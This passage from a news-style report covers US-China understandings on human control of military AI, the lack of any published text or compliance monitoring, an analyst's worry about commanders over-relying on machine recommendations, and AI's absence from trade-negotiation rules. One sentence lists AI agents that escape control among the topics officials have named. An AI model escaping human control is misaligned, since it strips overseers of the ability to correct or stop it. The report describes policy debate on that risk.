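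This is the closest the two governments have come to banning automatic threats, and it goes further than the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. But both governments included the 2024 statement in their accounts of the meeting, whereas VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the latest talks included the new understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

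It was unclear in late November whether the round of dialogue due that month had taken place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they may also settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

Neither government appears to have publicly proposed rules for AI in negotiation. The topics Bessent has named include AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, but not the use of AI to negotiate. Like the earlier pledges, the Shenzhen understanding does not rule out using software to run trade talks and impose economic penalties.
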